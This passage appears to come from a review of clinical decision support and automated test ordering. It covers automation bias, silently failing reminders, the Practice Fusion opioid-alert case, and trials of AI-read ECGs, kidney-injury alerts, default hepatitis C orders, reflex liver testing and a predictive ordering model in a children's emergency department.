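Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no advice appeared. Experimenters have mostly studied errors of commission, usually with software that interprets a test. A wrong interpretation can lead to the wrong next test or treatment.

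Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 doctors in training a short case and an electrocardiogram (ECG). Some doctors' copies of the ECG included a wrong computer interpretation. It did not change how the doctors read the ECG, but 30 percent of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that studies that measure only clinicians' interpretations will underestimate the effect of computer errors. They used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in other cases.

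*Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that computers had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories that guide whether a woman needs further tests. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting the categories. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

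| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large differences do not measure automation bias alone. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved unaided, which would widen the gap. The researchers may also have chosen mammograms that were hard to classify. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice did reduce accuracy below what participants achieved without advice.

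Clinicians and software can also make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this by running an AI assistant in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they could not. Automation bias could therefore explain at most about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

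The assistant still helped overall. Physicians included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. The study involved only 13 physicians, who could not use their normal reference sources, and the assistant's maker took part in the research. But the result illustrates why automation bias alone is a poor reason to reject advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the program's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. A program that sometimes misleads clinicians this way is still worth using if it corrects more mistakes than it causes.

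### Reminders that silently stop

Errors of omission are harder to detect, because a clinician can override only advice that appears. The thyroid reminder for patients on amiodarone began to fail after the drug's internal code changed in November 2009. In February 2013, a member of Wright's team was demonstrating the software for a comparison of vendors' systems when the reminder did not appear for test patients who had taken amiodarone for over a year and had never had the thyroid test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed. About 29 percent of the expected reminders had failed to appear in that time.

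The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years, and investigated the unusual patterns.

| Fault | Effect | Estimated number of alerts | How people noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test reminder | Missing alerts | 9,774 | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test reminder for two-year-olds | Missing alerts | 176,708 | From the graphs, after it had resumed |
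| All reminders, after a software upgrade | Extra alerts | 859,182 | Users complained immediately |
| Reminder to prescribe drugs such as aspirin | Extra alerts | 69,592 | Users complained almost immediately |

Clinicians were evidently good at catching unnecessary alerts, though the hospital still took 19 days to stop the extra ones about aspirin. They were poor at catching missing alerts, because when no reminder appears, a clinician can't easily tell whether the system has failed or the patient doesn't need the test. The reminder for lead testing had started working again without anyone documenting the repair. The official change log was blank and an automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

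Most hospitals in the researchers' survey also depended on users to find faults. Of the 29 chief medical information officers, 24 had learned of malfunctions from user reports and only 9 from ongoing system tests. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached users. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from a range of organisations, including alerts that appeared wrongly and alerts that failed to appear.

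Hospitals could detect many silent faults by monitoring the number of alerts. Wright's team used the long-term trend and the day of the week to estimate how many alerts should have appeared each day, then compared that estimate with the actual number. A hospital could run the same comparison continuously, though it would detect a sudden stop, as with the lead reminder, sooner than a gradual decline, as with the thyroid reminder.

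### Alerts paid for by a drug maker

Software can also work as its designers intended and still give bad advice. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to tens of thousands of clinicians, usually for free, and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted taking an illegal payment from an opioid manufacturer, under a contract worth $959,700, for alerts designed to increase sales of the manufacturer's extended-release opioids.

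The alerts concerned clinical assessment, not laboratory tests. One encouraged clinicians to record a pain score. Another suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more out of 10. The last prompted a follow-up plan, with a menu that listed opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal options alongside physiotherapy and milder painkillers. National guidelines published in March 2016, before the alerts went live, favoured non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and advised against starting with extended-release opioids.

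The manufacturer's marketing staff helped to design the alerts, and Practice Fusion projected extra opioid revenue of between $8.5 million and $11.3 million. The companies had earlier discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it. They took most of the treatment menu from a medical article but left out the addiction-risk questionnaires and urine drug tests it also recommended. The alerts therefore steered clinicians towards information that could justify an opioid prescription, without prompting checks that might have revealed reasons against one.

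The alerts ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions, but this comparison alone cannot show how many, because clinicians who treated more patients in pain would have received more alerts.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements, but there was no finding of liability on those claims.

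A clinician had little chance of spotting the problem from a single alert, because recording a patient's pain score is ordinary good practice. An expert reviewing the charts might well have agreed with accepting the prompt. The bias came from the companies' choice of questions and from a payment that clinicians could not see on the screen. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before clinicians saw it.

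## Do recommended tests find more disease and help patients?

Recommending a test can uncover disease that clinicians would otherwise miss, but there is little evidence that it makes patients healthier. In three trials, software that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) increased new diagnoses of weak heart function by about a third. A different ECG alert reduced deaths in a large Taiwanese trial, but it warned of danger without recommending a particular test. Alerts for kidney injury have not clearly reduced deaths, and in one trial more patients died at two of the six hospitals when clinicians received the alerts.

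Most trials of decision support measure process outcomes, meaning what clinicians did, such as ordering a test. Patient outcomes, meaning what happened to patients' health, are much harder to change. A recommended test helps only if the patient has it, it finds something, the finding changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better than the old one. The overall benefit is roughly a product:

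events prevented = patients flagged × increase in share tested × share of extra tests that find disease × share of those patients treated × reduction in risk from treatment

Every factor after the first is less than one, so a large effect on testing can become a very small effect on health.

### The EAGLE trial

Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. A value of 50 percent or less is a sign of weak heart function, which can be present before symptoms appear. An echocardiogram (heart ultrasound) measures ejection fraction directly but costs too much to give to everyone. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, therefore developed software that uses an ordinary ECG to identify patients who probably have a low ejection fraction.

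Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* describes the EAGLE trial, in which Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) tested the software. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in Minnesota and Wisconsin, with 358 clinicians, to receive the software's results or to provide usual care. Over eight months, the software read the ECGs of 22,641 adults with no known heart failure and flagged 6 percent of them. Clinicians in the usual-care group did not see the results.

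For flagged patients, the report recommended that the clinician "consider ordering an echocardiogram", according to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*. Clinicians also received an e-mail, and more e-mails if they neither ordered the test nor explained why not.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many flagged patients had the ultrasound.

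| | Usual care | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 664 | 692 |
| Flagged patients who had the ultrasound | 253 (38.1%) | 343 (49.6%) |
| Flagged patients who did not | 411 (61.9%) | 349 (50.4%) |
| New diagnoses among flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| New diagnoses among all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The advice therefore produced about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened, about three of them in flagged patients. The other two were in patients for whom the software had recommended no tests. This could be chance, or the trial may have made clinicians more watchful in general.

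The extra ultrasounds were worthwhile for finding disease. The published percentages work out to about 135 diagnoses among the 343 flagged patients scanned in the advice group (39 percent) and about 96 among the 253 scanned under usual care (38 percent). If clinicians had already been choosing the patients most likely to be ill, scanning more patients should have lowered the share diagnosed. That share did not fall, so usual care was probably missing patients who were just as likely to be ill.

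### The 349 patients without an ultrasound

Half of the flagged patients in the advice group did not have the recommended test during the trial. If weak heart function was as common among them as among those who did, about 137 of them had it. That is almost four times the roughly 35 extra diagnoses that the advice produced in flagged patients. The true number is probably lower, because clinicians may have decided against the test for patients who seemed unlikely to benefit.

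For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (2022), Barry, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 29 of the trial's clinicians, from the teams that had followed the advice most and least often. Some clinicians had good reasons not to order an ultrasound. One flagged patient had end-stage liver failure, and others had known heart disease or needed cancer treatment more urgently. Some patients had already had an ultrasound, and clinicians had no clear guidance on when to repeat it.

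Other reasons concerned how the advice was delivered. The e-mails were not timed to patient visits, so acting on one could mean an unplanned half-hour telephone call. They always went to the patient's primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some recipients did not know whether following up was their job. Clinicians also worried about the cost to patients. Some stopped paying attention. One said of alerts about patients with known heart disease, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding."

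Some tests may also be missing because patients didn't attend, since the trial counted completed ultrasounds and patients often miss tests that need a separate appointment. The counts don't show how many of the 349 patients fall into each group, so we can't assume that the advice was ignored in every case.

Mayo Clinic also reports that clinicians who followed the advice most often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed it least. This is only weak evidence that clinicians who followed it less should have ordered more ultrasounds, because those who followed it most tended to have less experience with complex patients. A clinician whose patients have several serious illnesses may have more good reasons not to order an ultrasound.

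A similar problem affects comparisons between patients who have a recommended test and those who receive usual care. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which software selected patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation for testing. Clinicians diagnosed this or a related rhythm disorder in 5.63 percent of all high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.93 percent of those under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among high-risk patients who had the test, the figure was 9.41 percent. But patients who attend for testing may differ from those who do not, so only the comparison of all high-risk patients preserves the benefit of randomisation.

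### From diagnosis to heart failure

Thao and colleagues report that in EAGLE, 95.3 percent of patients with a diagnosis received at least one relevant prescription, although some may already have been taking these drugs for high blood pressure. They estimate from earlier studies that treatment lowers the yearly chance of developing heart failure from 9.8 to 6.5 percent.

These figures make it possible to follow the effect of the advice for the 692 flagged patients:

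| Step | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 692 |
| Extra ultrasounds | About 80 |
| Extra diagnoses | About 35 |
| Extra patients treated | About 33 |
| Cases of heart failure prevented per year | About 1 |

The last figure may be too high, because the treatment estimate applies to patients with an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, and many of the new diagnoses were milder. A trial with 22,641 patients could not reliably detect so small a difference in a few months, though the benefit would add up over the years. EAGLE was not designed to show whether patients benefited, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*.

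### More diagnoses without more tests

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested similar software on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not heart specialists. The software alerted doctors to a high risk of weak heart function, and the doctors decided what to do. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1 to 1.5 percent of patients.

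Doctors who saw the alerts did not order more ultrasounds. Among flagged patients, 231 of 629 (37 percent) in the alert group had one, compared with 248 of 583 (43 percent) in the group without alerts. But 34 percent of the alert group's scans found weak heart function, compared with 20 percent of the other group's. Doctors who saw the alerts also consulted heart specialists more often, which may have helped them choose the right patients to scan. The researchers did not plan that analysis in advance, so this is only a possible explanation.

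The overall rise in diagnoses is also less certain than it looks, because Tsai and colleagues changed their outcome measure. They had planned to count ejection fractions of 35 percent or less over 90 days in 84,000 patients, but instead counted values of 50 percent or less over 30 days. They updated the public registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients entered the trial. The trial found no significant increase in the most severe cases (30 percent or less). Deaths within 30 days were similar, at 4.3 percent with the alerts and 4.5 percent without.

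*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with one of pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening increased diagnoses by 36 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 64), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients. The paper rates the certainty of this evidence as high in its text but low in its summary table. The lower rating seems fairer, partly because the Nigerian trial gave every woman in the screening group an ultrasound, so it tested more than the effect of advice.

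### An alert that reduced deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, did find a benefit to patients. Their software used the ECG to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying and warned the doctor if the risk was high. In a trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its main result. Few such trials measure patient outcomes, though one trial of a language model in Kenya did.

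The alert raised concern about the patient in general, so the result does not show that recommending tests saves lives. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alert reduced deaths. Doctors who saw the alert may have ordered useful tests, or may have watched these patients more closely and treated them sooner.

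The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1 to 30 percent, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The fall in deaths from heart disease among flagged patients, from 2.4 to 0.2 percent, is implausibly large for an alert. About a tenth of the hospitals' patients scored high enough to trigger a warning, so this fall probably represents fewer than 20 deaths. If the two groups were similar in size, there were about 56 fewer deaths in total, so most of the reduction was probably in deaths from other causes. Closer general attention to patients would explain this pattern better than improved heart testing would. Several of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software, so an independent trial would be valuable.

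### Kidney-injury alerts and possible harm

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, usually causes no symptoms at first, and clinicians often overlook it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an interruptive alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert notified clinicians of the injury and linked to an order set of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. It made testing easier but did not recommend a specific test for the individual patient.

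The alert changed care only slightly. Clinicians ordered a urine test for 17.0 percent of patients within 24 hours, compared with 14.9 percent without the alert, and intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 percent in the other group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The alert did not improve health, which is unsurprising given how little care changed.

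The results at the two non-teaching hospitals were more worrying. Among the 765 patients there, 15.6 percent of the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of the comparison group. The death rate for similar patients at those hospitals was also 8.6 percent two years earlier, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. But the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and at the four teaching hospitals slightly fewer patients died with the alert.

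Wilson and colleagues checked whether the use of fluids and drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, but none did. They suggest that the alert might have distracted clinicians from more important problems or led them to give unnecessary treatment. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the alert killed patients, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that alerts are harmless. The hospitals had not asked patients for consent because they considered the risk minimal. The trial's safety board did not examine each hospital separately, so it could easily have missed a problem at two of the smaller ones.

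Adding more specific advice to alerts has not clearly helped patients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested a kidney alert combined with a package of recommended care in a study of 2,208 patients in China. Clinicians intervened more often, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies and found no significant difference in deaths with or without alerts. Kidney injuries were slightly less likely to worsen with alerts, but this result differed between randomised and non-randomised studies. Alerts were also associated with more dialysis, about 68 patients per 1,000 compared with 59 without alerts. Clinicians may have recognised more patients who needed dialysis, or started it unnecessarily,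 but the evidence is too weak to tell which.

### Harm from follow-up testing

In EAGLE, 343 flagged patients in the advice group had an ultrasound, and about 208 of them were false positives who did not have weak heart function. Some would have had an ultrasound anyway, so the advice should be judged by the increase over usual care. For every 100 flagged patients, the advice led to about six more ultrasounds that did not find weak heart function and five more that did. That is a good ratio for a serious condition and a safe test, but it would be much less acceptable if the follow-up test were an invasive biopsy.

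The Taiwanese alert for weak heart function may even have reduced unneeded ultrasounds. Scans that did not find the condition fell from 34 to 24 per 100 flagged patients. An alert can therefore reduce unneeded tests if it helps clinicians choose which patients to test instead of leading them to test more.

A safe test can still cause harm indirectly. Clinicians in EAGLE feared that extra ultrasounds would delay scans for patients who needed them more urgently. They also disliked calling patients who felt well to say, in one clinician's words, "I think you might have heart failure". Barry and colleagues did not measure how often such calls caused distress or how long other patients waited.

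An ultrasound can also reveal an unexpected problem, such as a minor valve problem, which may lead to more appointments and scans. This follow-up can help the patient if the finding is serious, but can only do harm if the finding would never have caused trouble. The EAGLE results do not show how often either happened. The kidney trials also do not show how much of the extra treatment came from additional tests rather than from the warning itself.

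The evidence on harm from dropping tests is more reassuring. PenTAG's 2010 review for Britain's health service found four studies that looked for harm after clinicians cancelled or delayed tests, and none found a significant increase in adverse events or use of care. The later ELMO trial of order sets in Belgium also found no increase in missed diagnoses.

### Is the advice worth its cost?

The same PenTAG review found that decision support significantly improved process outcomes or clinicians' performance in 15 of 24 studies. This count includes secondary outcomes, which gave each study more chances to show an improvement. Most of the studies came from a few American institutions. The reviewers called for randomised trials that also measure patient outcomes and full costs.

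They found only two studies of cost, with opposite results. In a Dutch study, spending on blood tests fell by 3 percent at clinics with decision support and rose by 2 percent at clinics without it. In a Spanish study, the yearly cost of laboratory tests rose from €41.80 to €47.20 per patient after the software was introduced. Neither result shows whether the software was good value, since a clinic can save money by omitting useful tests or spend more because it finds treatable disease.

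Thao and colleagues attempted a fuller calculation for EAGLE using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. They estimated that, over a lifetime, screening would cost an extra $386 per patient and add 0.0139 QALYs, or about five days in full health. That is $27,858 per QALY, well below the $100,000 they considered acceptable.

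The estimate depends heavily on the model, because the trial did not measure long-term health. The model assumed that ultrasounds produced no incidental findings, which are a source of both cost and harm. It also assumed that 33.8 percent of flagged patients without an ultrasound had an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, although ultrasounds in the advice group found this in only about 23 percent of flagged patients. In the model, scanning more patients therefore reduces the amount of disease as well as detecting it, which makes the advice look better than it should.

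The cost per extra diagnosis is easier to estimate. At the model's price of $50 per patient, the software would cost about $10,000 per extra diagnosis, because EAGLE screened about 200 patients for each one. The share of patients who had an ultrasound rose from 18.2 to 19.2 percent, or about two more ultrasounds per extra diagnosis, which adds $3,600 at the model's price. Most of the cost would come from running the software on everyone, so cheaper software would improve value more than avoiding a few unnecessary ultrasounds.

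## What changes when the system orders the test itself?

Patients complete more of the recommended tests, because the tests no longer depend on a clinician remembering to order them. In the closest direct comparison, 70 percent of hospital patients were screened for hepatitis C when the order was preselected, compared with 38 percent when an alert asked clinicians to place it. Laboratories can also run follow-up tests automatically on blood they already have. Automatic ordering helps less when the patient has to come back for the test, and it is harder to justify when the test carries a risk.

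The arrangements differ in how much a person still has to do for each patient:

| Arrangement | What has to happen before there is an order | Who can stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A clinician agrees and places the order | Nobody needs to |
| Default order | A clinician signs a list on which the test is already ticked | The clinician, by unticking it |
| Standing order | A nurse sees that the patient meets written criteria and orders the test | The nurse |
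| Reflex test | A clinician orders a first test, and its result meets a set rule | Usually nobody, once the sample is in the laboratory |
| Model-triggered order | Staff enter the patient's details, and the model's score passes a threshold | Staff who take the sample or perform the scan |

### A ticked box against an alert

Hepatitis C is a virus that can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer, and modern drugs clear it in more than 95 percent of treated patients. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer screening to eligible inpatients. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals first responded with an interruptive alert for patients born between 1945 and 1965. It prompted the clinician to order the test or give a reason for not ordering it.

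Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues compared this alert with a default order at two of the hospitals (*Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, 2022). They added the screening test, already ticked, to the order set that clinicians use to admit patients. Staff would take the blood with the next morning's samples unless the clinician unticked the test and gave a reason.

The trial included 7,634 patients and had a stepped-wedge design, in which every site starts with the old arrangement and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time. Both hospitals used the alert for the first three months. Hospital B then switched to the default order, and hospital A switched in the last period.

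| Period | Screened at hospital A | Screened at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2020 | 37.5% (alert) | 30.8% (alert) |
| September 2020 to January 2021 | 42.6% (alert) | 66.2% (default order) |
| January to April 2021 | 72.1% (default order) | 71.1% (default order) |

Overall, clinicians ordered the test for 42.4 percent of patients with the alert and 80.5 percent with the default order. With the alert, 38.1 percent of patients completed the test, compared with 69.9 percent with the default order. Mehta and colleagues estimated the increase in completed tests at 31.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 29.7 to 33.8).

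That estimate is probably a little high, because screening was also rising for other reasons. When hospital B switched, its rate rose by 35 points, but the rate also rose by 5 points at hospital A, which had not switched. When hospital A switched, its rate rose by about 30 points, and hospital B's rose by another 5. Subtracting the background rise leaves an effect of roughly 25 to 30 points. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because the researchers calculated it as if they had randomised thousands of patients, when they had randomised two hospitals. Still, the rate jumped at each hospital when it introduced the default order, and few reminders have had an effect nearly as large.

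The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the tick itself, because the new order also sat in a list that clinicians were already using and took fewer clicks than the alert. A hospital that copied only one of these features might see a smaller increase.

Although the default order led to more testing, completed tests found an active infection nearly as often as under the alert (about 1.5 percent versus 1.7 percent). The share of all eligible patients found to have an active infection rose from 0.7 percent under the alert to 1.1 percent under the default order, or about 13 more patients, although chance could explain that difference.

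A default order does not help with the steps after the result, so the health system also set up a team to contact infected patients. The team approached 46 of the 49 patients it identified and connected 39 with a clinician. Of the 27 who stayed within the health system for treatment, 16 received a prescription for antiviral drugs.

Defaults can prompt unnecessary tests just as effectively as necessary ones. The alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a default to remove repeat HbA1c tests, but a hospital that preselected a low-value test on its admission list would presumably increase overtesting by the same mechanism. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their order may have screened some patients who had already had the test elsewhere.

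### Standing orders for nurses

A standing order is a protocol, approved in advance, that lets a nurse order specified tests for any patient who meets its criteria. Emergency departments use these orders (often called medical directives) so that patients can have tests while they wait and the doctor can see the results at the first examination. The pharmacists who ordered missing blood tests in Raebel's trial had a role similar to that of these nurses.

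*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care* (Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes the drawbacks of standing orders. Nurses can apply only a limited number of protocols at once, and they apply them inconsistently. Hospitals have been slower to use them for children, partly because some tests are harder on a child. For example, a small child may need a catheter to provide a urine sample, which an adult can usually give on request. A standing order removes the wait for a doctor, but the test still depends on a busy nurse remembering a rule, which is the problem reminders were meant to correct.

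### Reflex tests in the laboratory

A laboratory runs a reflex test automatically when an earlier test gives a particular result, so nobody has to remember to order it. Screening for hepatitis C, for example, begins with an antibody test, which shows whether a person has ever been exposed to the virus. If the result is positive, a second test for the virus's genetic material (RNA) shows whether the infection is still active. When the laboratory runs this second test only on request, some patients are never tested for RNA.

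*Hepatitis C Virus Reflex Testing Protocol in an Emergency Department* describes a hospital that made the second test, for viral RNA, automatic in January 2019. The hospital completed 55 percent of the RNA tests due in the five months before the change and 87 percent in the five months after. About 63 percent of the completed tests found an active infection in both periods, so the patients who had previously gone without the test were probably just as likely to be infected as those who got it.

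But the number of patients who went on to receive care for hepatitis hardly changed, from 45 before to 46 after. If all of them had an active infection, the share of known infected patients who reached care fell from 31 percent to 27 percent. The two periods were not strictly comparable, because the screening alert fired only about half as often in the second. Even so, the reflex test seems to have removed one bottleneck, and the next seems to be getting patients with known infections into care.

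### Liver tests in Dundee

The health service in Tayside, the Scottish region around Dundee, has built a much longer chain of reflex tests. General practitioners (GPs) often order a panel of liver blood tests. In a study of more than 95,000 patients in the region, 21.7 percent had at least one abnormal result, and only half of those had any further tests. Following up every abnormal result by hand would be laborious and often fruitless. In another British study, fewer than 5 percent of people with an abnormal result had a specific liver disease.

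Nobes, Leith and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, describe the system that they and their colleagues developed. The GP orders it like any other blood test, but also ticks boxes for the patient's body mass index, whether the patient drinks more than 14 units of alcohol a week, and whether the patient has features of metabolic syndrome (a cluster of risk factors such as obesity and high blood pressure). The practice takes enough blood at the start for all the tests that might follow. The laboratory first measures five substances, and its software decides what to do next:

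| First results | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Alanine aminotransferase (ALT) above 30 units per litre | Runs the full set of further tests |
| Only alkaline phosphatase raised, at 131 to 200 units per litre | Runs no further tests and advises a repeat in three months |
| Only alkaline phosphatase raised, above 200 units per litre | Runs the full set |
| Only bilirubin raised, at 22 to 60 micromoles per litre | Runs two tests to check for Gilbert syndrome, a harmless inherited condition |
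| Bilirubin above 60 micromoles per litre | Runs the full set |

The full set of tests checks for hepatitis B and C, iron overload, autoimmune disease and an inherited protein deficiency. For patients under 45, it can also include a test for Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The software combines some of the results into a score for liver fibrosis (scarring). If the score is high or unclear, the laboratory runs a more expensive test called Enhanced Liver Fibrosis (ELF).

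The GP receives the results with at least one of 33 prepared conclusions. Each gives the probable diagnosis or a description of the abnormality, and a plan, including whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The designers compared an early version of these criteria with the opinions of liver specialists on 323 patients. The criteria and the specialists agreed on the diagnosis in 82.4 percent of cases and on referral in 91.3 percent. In 1.5 percent of cases, the criteria would have left the patient with the GP when the specialist wanted a hospital assessment.

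Six general practices tried the system in another stepped-wedge trial in 2015 and 2016. It increased diagnoses of liver disease by 43 percent and helped GPs reach a diagnosis in 67 percent of cases. It cost £284 per correct diagnosis. In the researchers' lifetime model, it saved the health service £3,216 per person, although GP visits and hospital referrals rose at first because more patients had a disease to follow up.

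The result is promising but is based on few patients. The trial included 490 people with abnormal results under usual care but only 64 under the new system, out of 229 tested. The saving also depends on assumptions about how early diagnosis changes the course of liver disease over many years, which a short trial could not measure.

Tayside made the system available to all its GPs in August 2018, and they used it 11,043 times in three years. The software ordered the full set of tests in 73 percent of cases and a partial set in 6 percent. These rates are high partly because many GPs used the system to follow up a result they already knew was abnormal. The system found possible fibrosis in 2,058 people. About half of its conclusions included no cause, and the most common was a raised ALT with otherwise negative tests.

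Nobes and colleagues report that the system recommended considering referral for only about a quarter of the tests, and suggest that the other patients could safely avoid a hospital visit. The system prevented fewer referrals than that, because GPs would never have referred many of these patients.

A system that orders tests itself also repeats any mistake in its design. The system reported a possible alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, the inherited protein disorder, in 5 percent of all requests, although liver disease from this cause is rare. Each report led the laboratory to send a sample away for costly further analysis, and may have worried patients needlessly. The developers are considering a stricter cut-off, or running the test only when there are signs of fibrosis, which would raise the pre-test probability.

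Human judgement therefore still matters a great deal in Dundee, but people exercise it when they write the rules. The designers set the ALT threshold at 30 units per litre, below the laboratory's usual upper limit of 55, because they thought the usual limit missed early disease. That decision determines whether thousands of patients have further tests. A committee can correct the threshold for everyone, but a clinician cannot override it for an individual patient once the sample arrives.

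### Orders placed by a predictive model

The Dundee rules act on a laboratory result. Singh and colleagues wanted software to order tests before anyone had examined the patient, using only what a nurse records on arrival, such as age, temperature, heart rate, symptoms and written notes. They trained models on these details from 77,219 visits to the emergency department of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto between July 2018 and June 2019.

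To avoid copying doctors' ordering habits, the researchers trained the models to predict diagnoses, and the software then matched each diagnosis to a test. If a child seemed likely to have a broken forearm, for example, the software would order an X-ray.

The study was a simulation. The researchers trained the models on earlier visits and tested them on the last 30 percent of the year's visits, but no child had a test because of a prediction. They set each threshold high so that the software would order few unneeded tests, which meant missing many needed ones. These are the results for the best type of model, a neural network:

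| Test | Orders counted as correct | Needed tests that the model ordered | Extra testing | Average wait for an order in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine dipstick | 91% | 30% | 3% | 183 minutes |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 86% | 10% | 2% | 163 minutes |
| Electrocardiogram | 84% | 60% | 12% | 136 minutes |
| Bilirubin blood test | 94% | 90% | 6% | 131 minutes |
| Forearm X-ray | 77% | 10% | 3% | 123 minutes |
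| Testicular ultrasound | 88% | 40% | 6% | 78 minutes |

The researchers calculated that children could have a test about 165 minutes sooner, on average, if the software ordered it. That figure is the time between the nurse's assessment and the doctor's order. It is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than an estimate, because a child might still wait for the ultrasound machine or for a doctor to read the result.

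If the published rates held for the whole year, the software would have placed about 5,900 correct orders and 700 unneeded ones. It would have ordered about a third of the needed tests and placed orders at at most 8 percent of visits. In total, 22.3 percent of patients had at least one of the six tests. Singh and colleagues write that the software could streamline care for that whole share, which includes patients the models would have missed.

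The figures for extra testing also undercount unneeded tests. An order counted as correct if a doctor had ordered the same test or the child had a related diagnosis, so matching a doctor's needless order counted as correct. Doctors ordered 9,348 urine dipsticks, and only 1,271 children had a related diagnosis. Many of the other tests were useful for ruling out an infection, but the study cannot show how many. The urine model also made more false-positive errors for girls aged 2 to 10 than for boys of the same age, so a live system might order more unneeded tests for girls.

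The design limits the harm from missed cases because a child whom the software does not select still waits for a doctor, as before. If the software silently stopped working, as several of the Boston reminders did, care would return to its present speed, provided that doctors had not started to assume that a child without an order did not need the test.

### Tests that need the patient

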